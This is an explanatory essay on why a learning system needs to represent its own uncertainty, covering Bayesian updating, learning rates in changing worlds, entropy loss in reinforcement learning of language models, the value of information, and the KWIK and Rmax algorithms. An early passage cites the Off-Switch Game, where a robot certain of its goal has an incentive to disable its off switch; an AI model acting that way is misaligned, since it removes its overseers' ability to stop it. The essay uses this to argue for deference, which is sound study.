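# Why a learning system must represent what it does not know

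## The claim and the terms it needs

Representing uncertainty means keeping, along with a belief, some record of how likely the belief is to be wrong. A weather service does this when it forecasts a 30% chance of rain instead of a dry day. A learner (a person, an animal, or a computer program that changes its behaviour with experience) could in principle hold only a single best guess, act on it, and replace it when things go wrong. Statisticians call a best guess with no record of its uncertainty a point estimate.

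The claim is that a learner that does not represent its own ignorance cannot revise its beliefs by the right amount, choose what to find out, or see a reason to let a better-informed party decide.

The words "by the right amount" matter in the first part because a learner with only a point estimate can still change it, for example by moving it a tenth of the way towards each new result. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025) points out that this method requires storing only one prediction. But the fraction stays the same whether the learner has tried one croissant from a bakery or a hundred, while in a stable world the correct fraction shrinks with experience.

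The second part is close to a remark in Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Socrates asks a boy which line would give a square of twice the area. The boy confidently answers that he should double the side, which would give four times the area. He begins to search only after Socrates has brought him to see that he does not know. Socrates then asks Meno whether the boy would have tried to learn what he thought he already knew, and Meno thinks he would not.

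Philosophers still argue over the rule behind that exchange. Haziza, in *Norms of Inquiry*, states it as an "ignorance norm": one ought not to know the answer to a question and inquire into it at the same time. A common objection is the case of Ann, who knows she locked her door but goes back to check, which many people find sensible. Her case is evidence against the view that inquiry should stop at knowledge, but it doesn't undermine the present claim, because Ann has a reason to check only if she allows that she might be wrong. A learner can come across information by trying things at random, but it cannot prefer one question to another without some sense of what it does not know.

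The third part also needs qualifying, because an engineer can wire obedience to a stop command into a machine with no uncertainty involved. The claim concerns agents that work out what to do from their goals. One example is the robot in *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017). If that robot is certain of its goal, it has an incentive to disable its own off switch unless the human at the switch is perfectly rational.

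### A worked example

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions based on what it believes. Suppose the agent is a household robot that finds a box of old papers while clearing a garage. The robot does not know whether the owner wants to keep the papers or considers them rubbish. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Throwing out rubbish might have a utility of 10, throwing out papers the owner wanted −40, and leaving the box alone 0. The agent's reward function is the rule that scores outcomes, and the agent tries to maximise that score. Engineers may write the rule by hand or have a program estimate it from data, and either way it can differ from what the people concerned want.

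Based on the other boxes in the garage, the robot assigns a 70% probability to this box holding rubbish. That is its prior, its probability before it takes the next piece of evidence into account. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Throwing the box out has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0. So the robot leaves the box, even though it most likely holds rubbish. A robot that kept only the point estimate "it's rubbish" would expect the full 10 and throw the box out.

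Now the robot notices thick dust on the lid. Suppose 90% of rubbish boxes gather such dust, and 30% of wanted ones. Bayes's rule gives the new probability, the posterior. It multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

P(rubbish | dust) = (0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.72 = 0.875

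At 87.5% the expected utility of throwing the box out rises to 3.75, and the decision flips.

If the prior is 1 instead of 0.7, evidence can no longer change the result. The prior for "wanted" is then 0, so the second term in the denominator vanishes and the fraction equals 1 for any evidence that is possible if the box is rubbish. Now suppose the owner walks in and cries out at the sight of the box, which is a thousand times more likely if the papers matter to her. The probability that the box is rubbish drops from 87.5% to below 1% for the robot that began at 0.7, but stays at 1 for the robot that began certain.

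The certain robot would not ask her either. It expects 10 from acting at once, and less than 10 from checking first or leaving the choice to her, because both take some trouble. The robot at 70% expects 7 from letting an owner who knows her own mind decide, and at most 0 from deciding alone. Deference means leaving a decision to someone else when you could have made it yourself. It is worthwhile here only because the robot's own probabilities allow for the owner knowing better. The certain robot may well be right about the box, since on these numbers it would be right seven times in ten, but it could not detect the other three cases from its own calculations.

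### Two coins

The robot could resolve all of its uncertainty by asking its owner, who knows the answer. Other uncertainty is harder to resolve. Suppose an agent has two coins and knows that the first is fair. The second, which nobody has tossed yet, comes from a workshop that makes two kinds of coin in equal numbers, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. The agent gives each coin a 50% chance of landing heads on its first toss.

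If each coin lands heads on its first toss, the agent's probability of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the fair coin. For the workshop coin, Bayes's rule raises the probability of the heads-heavy hypothesis from 50% to 80%, so the probability of another head becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A second head raises the probability of heads on the next toss to about 76%. If the coin is heads-heavy, that probability settles at 80% with further tosses.

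The tosses gradually removed the learner's ignorance, which is uncertainty that more evidence would reduce. They left chance, the variation that remains however much the learner knows. Technical papers call ignorance "epistemic" uncertainty and chance "aleatoric" uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses a similar pair of coins to separate the balance of evidence from its weight. The balance is even for both coins, but the weight is large for a coin with a hundred recorded tosses and nil for an untried one. Asking the learner about the next two tosses together can distinguish its beliefs about the two coins, while asking about only the next toss cannot.

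The line between ignorance and chance is less clear than the example of the coins suggests. A die roll is the standard example of chance, but *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that it is also a purely physical process, so someone who measured the throw closely enough might predict it. The line also depends on the hypotheses available to the learner. If its model is too simple to capture some pattern in the data, one school of thought counts the remaining error as chance, while another counts it as ignorance because a better model would remove it. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) traces this disagreement to the choice of definitions.

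Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, found a sharper problem in the phrase "more evidence". Suppose all of a learner's examples come from one region, where every label is a fair coin flip, and it has to predict a label in a second region, where a hidden bit, 0 or 1, fixes the labels. A million more examples from the first region would leave its prediction at 50%, but one example from the second would reveal the bit. Machine-learning researchers commonly define ignorance as whatever more training data would remove. By that definition the learner's doubt is not ignorance, even though knowing the bit would remove it. The natural repair is to define ignorance by what evidence of any kind would remove, and to accept that a learner can be ignorant in ways that more of its usual data will never reduce.

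In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) start from a decision, because researchers have attached several incompatible formulas to each of the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". They measure uncertainty as the loss an agent expects from the action its own beliefs recommend. If loss means falling short of the best available outcome, the robot's uncertainty about the box was 7 before it saw the dust, because leaving the box would fall short by 10 with probability 0.7. Afterwards it was 5, because throwing the box out would fall short by 40 with probability 0.125. Under this definition, two agents with the same beliefs but different aims can differ in how uncertain they are. The plainer distinction is mostly enough for the three-part claim, since the learner needs to know whether anything remains to be learned.

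### Having uncertainty, representing it, reporting it

A system has uncertainty when its evidence leaves a question open, even if nothing inside it tracks this. For example, a thermometer that has drifted by an unknown amount gives doubtful readings, but nothing in it registers the drift. A system represents uncertainty when some internal state varies with how much it knows and affects what it does next. It reports uncertainty when it outputs a signal that someone else can use, such as "about 70%" or "not sure".

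In current software, these can occur without one another. Large language models, programs that learn from text to produce text, now often run as agents that keep notes from one task to the next. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), such an agent in existing memory systems infers something, such as a user's preference, from partial evidence and stores it as settled truth, without recording that the evidence was thin. Language models also appear to have internal signals of uncertainty that they often fail to put into words reliably, according to *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025). And a program that ends every answer with "this may be wrong" reports uncertainty without representing any, because it adds the same sentence whatever the evidence.

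Psychologists study much of this as metacognition, the ability to assess and regulate one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) divides it into monitoring, such as judging how likely an answer is to be right, and control, such as changing strategy in response to that judgement. Revision and inquiry require both monitoring and control, but they don't require a report. Deference sometimes needs one. An agent can hand over a decision because of a purely internal signal, but a person who has to judge when to step in usually has only the agent's report to go on.

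An outsider can also score an agent's reports. An agent is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its claims are true. For example, about 80% of the claims it gives 80% probability should be true. It is overconfident when it assigns more probability to its own answers than their accuracy warrants. Overconfidence already harms human learners. Liu and colleagues note that weak students often overrate their abilities and prepare too little.

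### How much the claim demands

The strong version of the claim requires the agent to assign explicit probabilities to hypotheses and update them by Bayes's rule or something close to it. A weaker version requires only that something in the system serve the same function as those probabilities.

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ask for more than the strong reading does. In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, they argue that a single probability distribution cannot fully express ignorance. The usual probability of 1/52 for drawing the ace of spades assumes a standard deck, and a Bayesian who has no idea what the deck contains must still pick a prior over possible decks. They propose that the learner instead use a set of distributions or another "second-order" measure.

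The objection has some force. The second coin's prior could be based on the crooked workshop it came from, but any prior for a coin found in the street is partly invented. Still, a Bayesian who spreads probability over the street coin's possible biases has already represented how it differs from a coin known to be fair, because a toss would change the belief about the street coin but not the belief about the fair one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges this reply but says it cannot justify preferring to bet on the fair coin. The three-part claim does not need that preference. It needs beliefs to change when they should, and ordinary probabilities can meet that requirement if the prior is acceptable.

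The simplest example on the weak side is a gambler playing a slot machine. Three wins in four plays and 300 in 400 give the same ratio, so a gambler who remembers only the ratio has a point estimate but can't tell how far the next result should shift it. Remembering both counts lets the gambler work that out without explicitly assigning a probability to any hypothesis.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, looked for something like those counts inside neural networks. They trained small networks with memory on ten prediction tasks and four tasks of choosing repeatedly between two slot machines, all of which have an ideal Bayesian solution that can be computed. Although Bayes's rule was not built into the networks, after training they predicted and chose almost exactly as the ideal agent would. The researchers could also translate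 the ideal agent's running totals into the networks' memory states. But untrained networks often did about as well on the measure that compares memory states alone, so the match in behaviour is stronger evidence. The tasks were also short, with 20 steps per episode.

That experiment shows that training can produce a stand-in for probabilities. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved that, in a certain sense, competence requires one. The proof turns prediction into bets. Suppose one of two bets wins 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent that achieves within 3% of the best possible success rate can choose the worse bet at most 4% of the time. If two different histories call for opposite bets, an agent that does this well after both must have a memory that distinguishes them. With enough bets of this kind, the memory must hold much of the information that a set of probabilities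 would. The theorems cover only the distinctions that the tasks test, and an agent with purely short-sighted goals can do without an accurate model. They also do not specify the form of the memory, which could be a table of explicit probabilities or a pattern of network activity that nobody knows how to read.

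## How uncertainty sets how much a learner changes its mind

The owner's cry had no effect on the robot that began certain about the box. Similarly, no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero, because Bayes's rule updates a prior by multiplying it. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, therefore proposed that no possibility should have a probability of zero. He called this Cromwell's rule, because Oliver Cromwell advised the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. The rule does not apply to questions that logic alone can settle, such as the millionth digit of π.

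Lindley describes a scientist who watches a sequence of zeros and ones and is certain that it comes from something like a fair coin. This scientist gives every other explanation a prior probability of zero, which no amount of data can change, and so still gives the next digit a 50% chance of being a one after 100 zeros in a row. Suppose a colleague gives one chance in a million to a process that produces only zeros, and the rest to the fair coin. Each zero is twice as likely under the all-zeros hypothesis, so every zero doubles its odds. After 20 zeros the two hypotheses are about equally probable, and after 30 the odds are about a thousand to one in favour of the all-zeros process.

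The rule is harder to follow than it sounds. A scientist who spreads belief over every possible bias of the coin will learn from a run of zeros. But if the digits strictly alternate, the scientist will keep forecasting about 50%, because half the digits so far were ones and the model can't represent a pattern. A model in which each digit can depend on the one before it can learn alternation but fails on a repeating 011. Lindley advises using a simple model but giving it a probability near one instead of exactly one, and abandoning it when the data look wrong for it. Otherwise, a learner whose hypotheses all miss the pattern can become confident in something false.

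### The size of a step

Suppose someone with a new job guesses that the drive to work takes 20 minutes on average. Individual trips vary around the average with a variance of 25, which means a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 5 minutes. That variation is chance. The driver's ignorance about the average has a variance of its own. If both follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, Bayes's rule reduces to a short formula:

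new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

K = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

K is the learning rate, the fraction of each prediction error that the learner adds to its estimate. Each reading shrinks the variance of that estimate to (1 − K) times its previous value, so K is smaller for the next reading.

Suppose ten trips in a row take 30 minutes. A driver with a prior variance of 25 starts with K = 1/2 and moves their estimate to 25 minutes after one trip. K then falls to 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The table compares this driver with others who differ only in how sure they were of their first guess.

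| Prior variance | First K | Estimate after one trip | Estimate after ten trips | Trips needed to reach 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.99 | 29.9 | 30.0 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 29.1 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 20.4 | 22.9 | 225 |
| 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | never |

The least certain driver looks best here only because every trip took 30 minutes. If the true average is 20 and the first trip took 30 through bad luck, that driver is wrong by 9.9 minutes, while the one with a variance of 1 is wrong by 0.4. The larger error fades because the first trip cuts the variance from 2,500 to about 25, and later trips then average out the bad one. If the uncertainty never falls and K stays at 0.99, the driver's estimate always nearly equals the latest trip's time, and will typically be about 5 minutes out even after years of driving. Someone who averaged the first 100 trips would typically be out by half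 a minute.

Another limitation of the formula is that K depends on the number of readings but not on their values. The driver with a prior variance of 1 became slightly more certain even after a trip that was ten prior standard deviations from the first guess. The formula assumes that the average stays fixed and that the learner knows how noisy the trips are.

### When the world changes

Suppose the driver with a prior variance of 25 has made 100 trips averaging 20 minutes when roadworks add ten minutes to the route. By then K has fallen to 1/102, so ten trips of 30 minutes raise the estimate only to 20.9 minutes.

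One remedy is to add a little variance before every trip, because the average may have drifted since the last one. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving quantities, does this. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* explains that the learner's uncertainty then settles at a level that depends on how fast the quantity drifts and how noisy the readings are. If the driver adds 1.25 before each trip, K settles at 0.2 and the ten slow trips bring the estimate to 28.9 minutes. The drawback is that the estimate is typically off by about 1.7 minutes while the road stays the same.

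In *The Silent Scholar Problem*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) propose something similar for language-model agents that judge whether claims are true. The agent counts the evidence for and against a claim, and multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor, such as 0.99, before adding each new observation. With a factor of 0.99, the total can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 observations. As long as evidence of both kinds keeps arriving, the agent's uncertainty never shrinks to zero.

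Forgetting at a constant rate throws away good data in quiet periods and reacts too slowly to a sudden jump, as O'Reilly (2013), *Making predictions in a changing world*, shows with simulations. O'Reilly's alternative also estimates whether a change has happened. Before each reading, the learner mixes its old beliefs with a small probability that the true value has jumped to a new, unknown one. A learner that expects a jump every 10 readings needs less evidence to conclude that one has occurred than a learner that expects one every 10,000. An odd reading is also stronger evidence of a jump when readings are usually steady. Once a jump looks likely, the learner becomes much less certain and revises its estimate in large steps, which shrink again as new readings come in.

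People can adjust their learning in this way. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* reports an experiment in which 47 people learned about rewards in both a stable and a volatile condition. Their learning rates, estimated from their responses, averaged 0.03 in the stable condition and 0.68 in the volatile one, where the best possible rate was 0.75. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* also found that learning rates changed with volatility, in a game where players chose between two cars. Players picked the car with the higher expected value 82% of the time when the odds were stable and 73% when the odds kept changing.

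O'Reilly's review cites Behrens and colleagues (2007), who found that the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, was more active in fast-changing environments where people learned quickly. In rats, activity there shifted when the better of two levers became the worse one, and the rats then tried both levers for a while without preferring either. O'Reilly suggests that the region may have more to do with dropping old beliefs than with forming new ones. People's learning rates also rose after surprises that widened their pupils but had nothing to do with the task, so the adjustment is not always sensible.

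However, some studies found lower learning rates in more volatile environments, so *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* calls the evidence equivocal. The theory describes what a good learner would do, and people appear to match it closely in some tasks but not in others.

### The objection from gradient descent

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Networks usually learn by gradient descent, in which training software moves each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error on the latest examples. In its basic form, this procedure does not record how uncertain each weight is. Yet gradient descent produced today's strongest AI systems, so it seems that a learner can revise itself very well without representing what it does not know.

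Part of the answer is that engineers supply what the procedure lacks by trying different step sizes and usually shrinking the steps as training goes on. In the commuting example, a schedule of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on gives the same estimates as a prior variance of 25, although the program doesn't represent a variance. Whoever wrote the schedule assumed that the road would not change and that the first guess was about as informative as one trip. If roadworks begin after trip 100, the program still takes a step of 1/102 on the next trip, and a person has to notice the problem and reset the schedule.

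A program can take over some of that supervision without using explicit probabilities. *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* describes a simulated brain circuit that raised its own learning rate when the payoffs kept changing, but not when they were merely unpredictable. In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) multiplied each gradient step by a trust weight between 0 and 1, which their program computed from how erratic its own recent learning had been. The weight fell when they corrupted the rewards in a simulation, and recovered gradually once the rewards were reliable again. They do not claim that the method would withstand an adversary who adapts to it.

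Gradient descent can also produce a second learner inside the network. Suppose engineers train a network with memory on thousands of short sequences of tosses, each from a new coin out of the crooked workshop. They score it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result of each toss. Of all the sequences that open with a head, 68% continue with another head. A forecast of 68% therefore has the best average score, and training pushes the network towards it. Training also pushes the network towards the best forecast after any other run of tosses. When training ends the weights stop changing, but the memory still updates with each toss and the forecasts move as a Bayesian's would. This is why the networks of Mikulik and colleagues came so close to the ideal agent. Their prior came from the training tasks and, like any other prior, it can be wrong. A network that has seen only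 80% and 20% coins would probably treat a 60% coin as an 80% one.

These cases show that a learner does not need explicit probabilities, but it does need something that makes its updates smaller as it accumulates knowledge and larger when the world changes. This can be a pattern in a network's memory or a schedule written by an engineer. If it is only a schedule, the updates will be the right size as long as the engineer's assumptions hold.

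### When a language model stops trying alternatives

Developers now teach language models to reason partly by reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training raises the probability of the solutions that scored above average. The model draws each next token (a word or piece of a word) from a set of probabilities called its policy. Although these probabilities are not beliefs about what is true, they determine which alternatives the model tries, and it learns only from those.

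In the simplest case the model chooses between two options and picks A with probability p. Its expected reward is p times A's reward plus (1 − p) times B's. Training does not change p directly. It changes an underlying score, and a small rise in that score changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The gradient is therefore:

p(1 − p) × (reward of A − reward of B)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.0099 when p = 0.99. So if a model gives the worse option a probability of 0.99, the push towards the better one is about 25 times weaker than at even odds. This is a special case of a rule in *CE-GPPO* (2025) that each option's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage (how much better it does than the average).

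Sampling adds to the problem. In eight attempts, a model that chooses A with probability p = 0.5 almost always tries both options, while a model at p = 0.99 has only about an 8% chance of trying B. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, scores each attempt against the others in its group, so the model learns nothing from eight attempts that all get the same reward.

Researchers track this loss of variety with entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. For two options it is 0.69 at even odds, 0.06 at 99 to 1, and 0 at certainty. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy drops sharply early in training unless engineers intervene, and that test scores level off as it runs out. They fitted the relation

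R = −a·e^H + b

where R is the test score, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score rises as entropy falls, until it reaches a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. Across eleven models from four families, Cui and colleagues found that 73% of the entropy had gone after 200 training steps, about a twelfth of the run, and that 76% of the eventual improvement had already happened. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 to within about 1%.

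They also worked out why entropy falls. The policy narrows when options that are already likely turn out better than average, because training makes them even more likely, and it widens when a rare option succeeds. In practice the narrowing dominates, and a small share of tokens accounts for much of it. Of their two remedies, Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises large changes in their probabilities. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for training software that includes both methods, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8% on seven mathematics tests with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. The gains for a 7-billion-parameter model were about two points.

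Later work supports Cui and colleagues' explanation of why entropy falls more strongly than it supports the fitted curve. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained models of two sizes with six methods. The formula behind that explanation predicted the direction of entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, but the level of entropy did not predict which model would be most accurate. KL-Cov had the best average score at the larger size but scored below GRPO at the smaller one. Clip-Cov was best at the smaller size, but at the larger one its accuracy on one test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its answers grew until they reached the length limit. Yu, Li and Wu ran each method only once per size, so chance may explain some of the differences.

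In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model must lose entropy to improve. They rewarded the model for entropy whenever its entropy fell below the level it had before training. Its accuracy on a mathematics contest kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without this reward. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that better performance requires losing entropy, but it is consistent with the idea that progress stops when entropy runs out. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared two runs with nearly identical entropy curves, and the one that learned from more examples per step did much better throughout.

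A policy can also have too much entropy. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an "entropy explosion", in which a policy becomes so random that the learning signal weakens, much as the driver with K at 0.99 revised the estimate too much after every trip. And entropy can fall without the policy learning anything. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded models at random, regardless of whether their answers were right. Entropy still fell, because GRPO limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, and that limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones. Jin and colleagues found a related problem when rewards did depend on correctness. After training, their model gave higher probability to both its right and wrong answers, and the gap between the two narrowed.

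Total entropy is a poor guide because it combines different kinds of variety. Yu and colleagues point out that it can fall because a model makes fewer mistakes, words the same solution in fewer ways, or has dropped a correct method it used to try. When they estimated the variety of correct methods separately, they found that every trained model they could assess had lost some, keeping between 84% and almost 100%. The models that kept more tended to solve more problems when given 64 attempts at each, but this comparison rests on only five or six models of each size.

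## How a learner decides what to find out

Trying an alternative usually means giving up something that already works, so a learner needs to judge which alternatives are worth trying. Decision theory measures this by the value of information, which is how much an agent expects learning something to improve its decisions.

Suppose a bet pays 10 or 0 with equal probability, and a safe option pays 4. An agent that has to choose now takes the bet, which has an expected utility of 5. If it can first learn how the bet will turn out, it will bet when it would win and play safe when it would lose, so it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The information is therefore worth 2, and the agent should buy it at any price below that. An agent that is certain of winning expects 10 with or without the information, so it values the information at zero.

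The answer's value shrinks well before the agent is certain. If the agent assigns winning a probability p of at least 0.4, the answer is worth 4 × (1 − p) to it, which is 0.4 at 90% and 0.04 at 99%. An agent that is 90% confident in a bet that really wins half the time would refuse to pay 1 for the answer, even though the answer would improve its results by 2 on average.

Unreliable answers can be worth something too. To the agent that gives the bet a 50% chance of winning, a tipster who is right 80% of the time is worth 1. A tipster who is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, because after a warning the bet would still have a 45% chance of winning and an expected utility of 4.5, so the agent would take it anyway.

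### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. He was answering the question of why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct given its evidence. As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had left a similar proof among his papers.

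The proof takes two lines. Let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of option a once the agent has learned answer e, and let a* be the option that looks best now. Whatever the answer, the option that then looks best is at least as good as a*:

max over a of EU(a | e) ≥ EU(a* | e)

Multiplying both sides by the probability of each answer and adding up gives:

Σ P(e) × [max over a of EU(a | e)] ≥ Σ P(e) × EU(a* | e) = EU(a*)

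The left side is the expected utility of learning first, and the right side is the expected utility of deciding now. They are equal only if a* would still be among the best options after every answer the agent thinks possible.

The theorem has several conditions. Looking must cost nothing, and Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, count time and missed opportunities as costs. The possible answers must form a partition, so that exactly one is true in any situation, and the agent must learn which one it is. The agent must update by Bayes's rule, then choose the option with the highest expected utility, and it must know in advance that it will do both. Neither the looking nor the choice may change the facts that the payoffs depend on.

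Even when all of this holds, a true answer can leave the agent worse off. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. They would stay in, but if they learn that it isn't raining, they go out. If it is windy, they then get 6 instead of 8. The theorem shows only that the expected gains, calculated from the person's own probabilities, outweigh such losses. Here, learning whether it is raining gains 6 if it is sunny, loses 2 if it is windy and changes nothing if it rains, for an average gain of 1.33.

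The partition condition is a stronger assumption than it looks. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with 60 unmarked positions and one hand, which a glance can locate only to within one position either side. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. Someone who treats the three as equally likely will therefore pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the position is even, and lose. When the hand is at an even position, two of the three are odd, so the glance is misleading then too, and the person would do better not to look. The case depends on two debatable assumptions. One is that people cannot tell exactly what evidence a glance gave them. If they could, they could work out that only a hand at 53 leaves those three positions. The other is that the glance gives the middle position less than half the probability, since the problem disappears at half or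 more. The first assumption does not hold for a learner that can read its own sensor log.

Good's theorem also fails for some agents that do not maximise expected utility, such as those with imprecise probabilities, according to *Can free evidence be bad?*

### A learner that may say "I don't know"

In practice, information is rarely free, and its value is hard to compute when one observation affects a long series of later choices. Many programs therefore use something simpler, a division between what the learner has settled and what it has not. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this division into a formal framework, known as KWIK after the paper's title. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses, one of which is true, and then repeats these steps:

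1. The environment presents a question, such as what a certain road will cost.
2. The learner gives an answer or outputs "I don't know".
3. If it gives an answer, that answer must be within a small margin ε of the truth. One worse answer and the whole run counts as a failure.
4. If it outputs "I don't know", it gets to observe the correct answer, possibly with some noise.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, another small number. A learner could meet that requirement by never answering, so the framework also limits how many times it may say "I don't know" over the whole run. Ideally the limit is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, 1/ε and 1/δ. The guarantee must hold for any sequence of questions, even one chosen by an opponent. This matters for a learner that explores because its own choices determine what it meets next, so it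 cannot assume that the next question will resemble the earlier ones.

The simplest general method is the enumeration algorithm, which works for any finite list of hypotheses if observations are free of noise. For each question, the learner computes what every remaining hypothesis predicts. If the predictions agree, it gives that answer. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", observes the correct answer and removes every hypothesis that was wrong. Each such observation removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner with N hypotheses outputs "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

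Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar that has one instigator and one peacemaker among its regulars. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there and the peacemaker is not. Suppose there are three regulars, Ada, Ben and Cleo, which makes six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. On the first night Ada and Ben come in. Some pairs imply a fight and others don't, so the owner, who is trying to predict fights, says "I don't know". A fight breaks out, so Cleo must be the peacemaker and the instigator is Ada or Ben. The owner can now predict that a night with all three will be peaceful, because both remaining pairs imply it. If Ada then comes in alone, the two pairs imply different outcomes, so the owner says "I don't know" again, then learns from the result who the instigator is. With ten regulars there are 90 pairs, so the owner says "I don't know" at most 89 times, while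 an owner who memorised the outcome for each group might say it 1,024 times.

When observations are noisy, a single one is not enough to answer a question. To learn a coin's probability of heads to within ε, with a risk of failure of at most δ, Li and colleagues' method outputs "I don't know" for the first (1/2ε²) × ln(2/δ) tosses and then reports the observed frequency. It outputs "I don't know" because its estimate of the probability is not yet reliable enough, not because each toss is random. For a margin of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, the method needs 185 tosses, and halving the margin takes four times as many.

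### The path that one learner never tries

Li and colleagues also give an example in which this bookkeeping changes what a learner does. An agent travels repeatedly from a start to a goal by one of three paths. Each stretch of road has three known numbers, which might describe its length, steepness and roughness. Its cost is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by a weight that the agent does not know. The true weights are [1, 2, 0], so a stretch with the numbers [1, 1, 1] costs 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The agent observes the cost of each stretch as it travels.

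All three paths include four stretches of [1, 1, 1], costing 12 in total. They differ in the rest:

| Path | Other stretches | True cost | Cost under the guess [1, 1, 1] | What one trip on the middle path establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] twice | 12 | 14 | 12 plus twice an unknown weight |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 | 14 |

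(Li and colleagues first give the bottom path's cost as 15 and later as 14. Their own numbers give 14.)

On the first trip, the agent takes the middle path because it has the fewest stretches. It finds that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. One kind of learner now looks for weights that fit these data, and the weights [1, 1, 1] fit them perfectly. Under those weights the middle path is the cheapest, so the learner keeps taking it forever. Every trip costs exactly what the learner predicted, so even with an ideal learning rate it would have no prediction error to correct.

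The second kind of learner works out which costs the data determine. The numbers [0, 1, 1] are [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so that stretch must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. A stretch of [0, 0, 0] costs nothing, so the bottom path costs 14. But no combination of the stretches the learner has travelled gives [0, 0, 1], so the top path's cost is still unknown. The learner provisionally assumes that the unknown stretches cost zero, which would make the top path the cheapest at 12, and tries it. It finds that they do cost zero, which lets it solve for all three weights, and it takes the top path from then on.

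The first learner estimated 14 for both the top and the bottom path. The data determine the value for the bottom path, since every set of weights that fits them gives 14. The estimate for the top path depended on which of those sets the learner happened to pick, but a point estimate stores the same number in both cases.

If the third weight had been 2 and the second 0, the first trip would have looked the same, but the top path would have cost 16. The second learner would have lost 3 on one trip and then gone back to the middle path for good. With d weights to learn, it can take a wrong path at most d times, because on each wrong trip it learns the cost of a stretch that it couldn't work out from earlier trips.

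### Optimism and sampling

The second learner took the top path because it was optimistic about the costs it did not know. Knowing that a cost was unknown would not have been enough on its own, because a learner that assumed the worst about unknown stretches would have stayed on the middle path too.

Rmax, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, applies the same optimism to an agent that moves between situations by taking actions. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each situation. Until the agent has tried an action often enough to estimate its results accurately, Rmax marks the action as unknown and plans as though it led to the largest possible reward. The agent then either does nearly as well as possible or runs into something unknown and learns from it. Li and colleagues explain that, because the unknowns run out, there is a guaranteed polynomial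 limit on the number of steps on which Rmax does clearly worse than the best. This guarantee is of little use where a single bad try could do irreversible harm.

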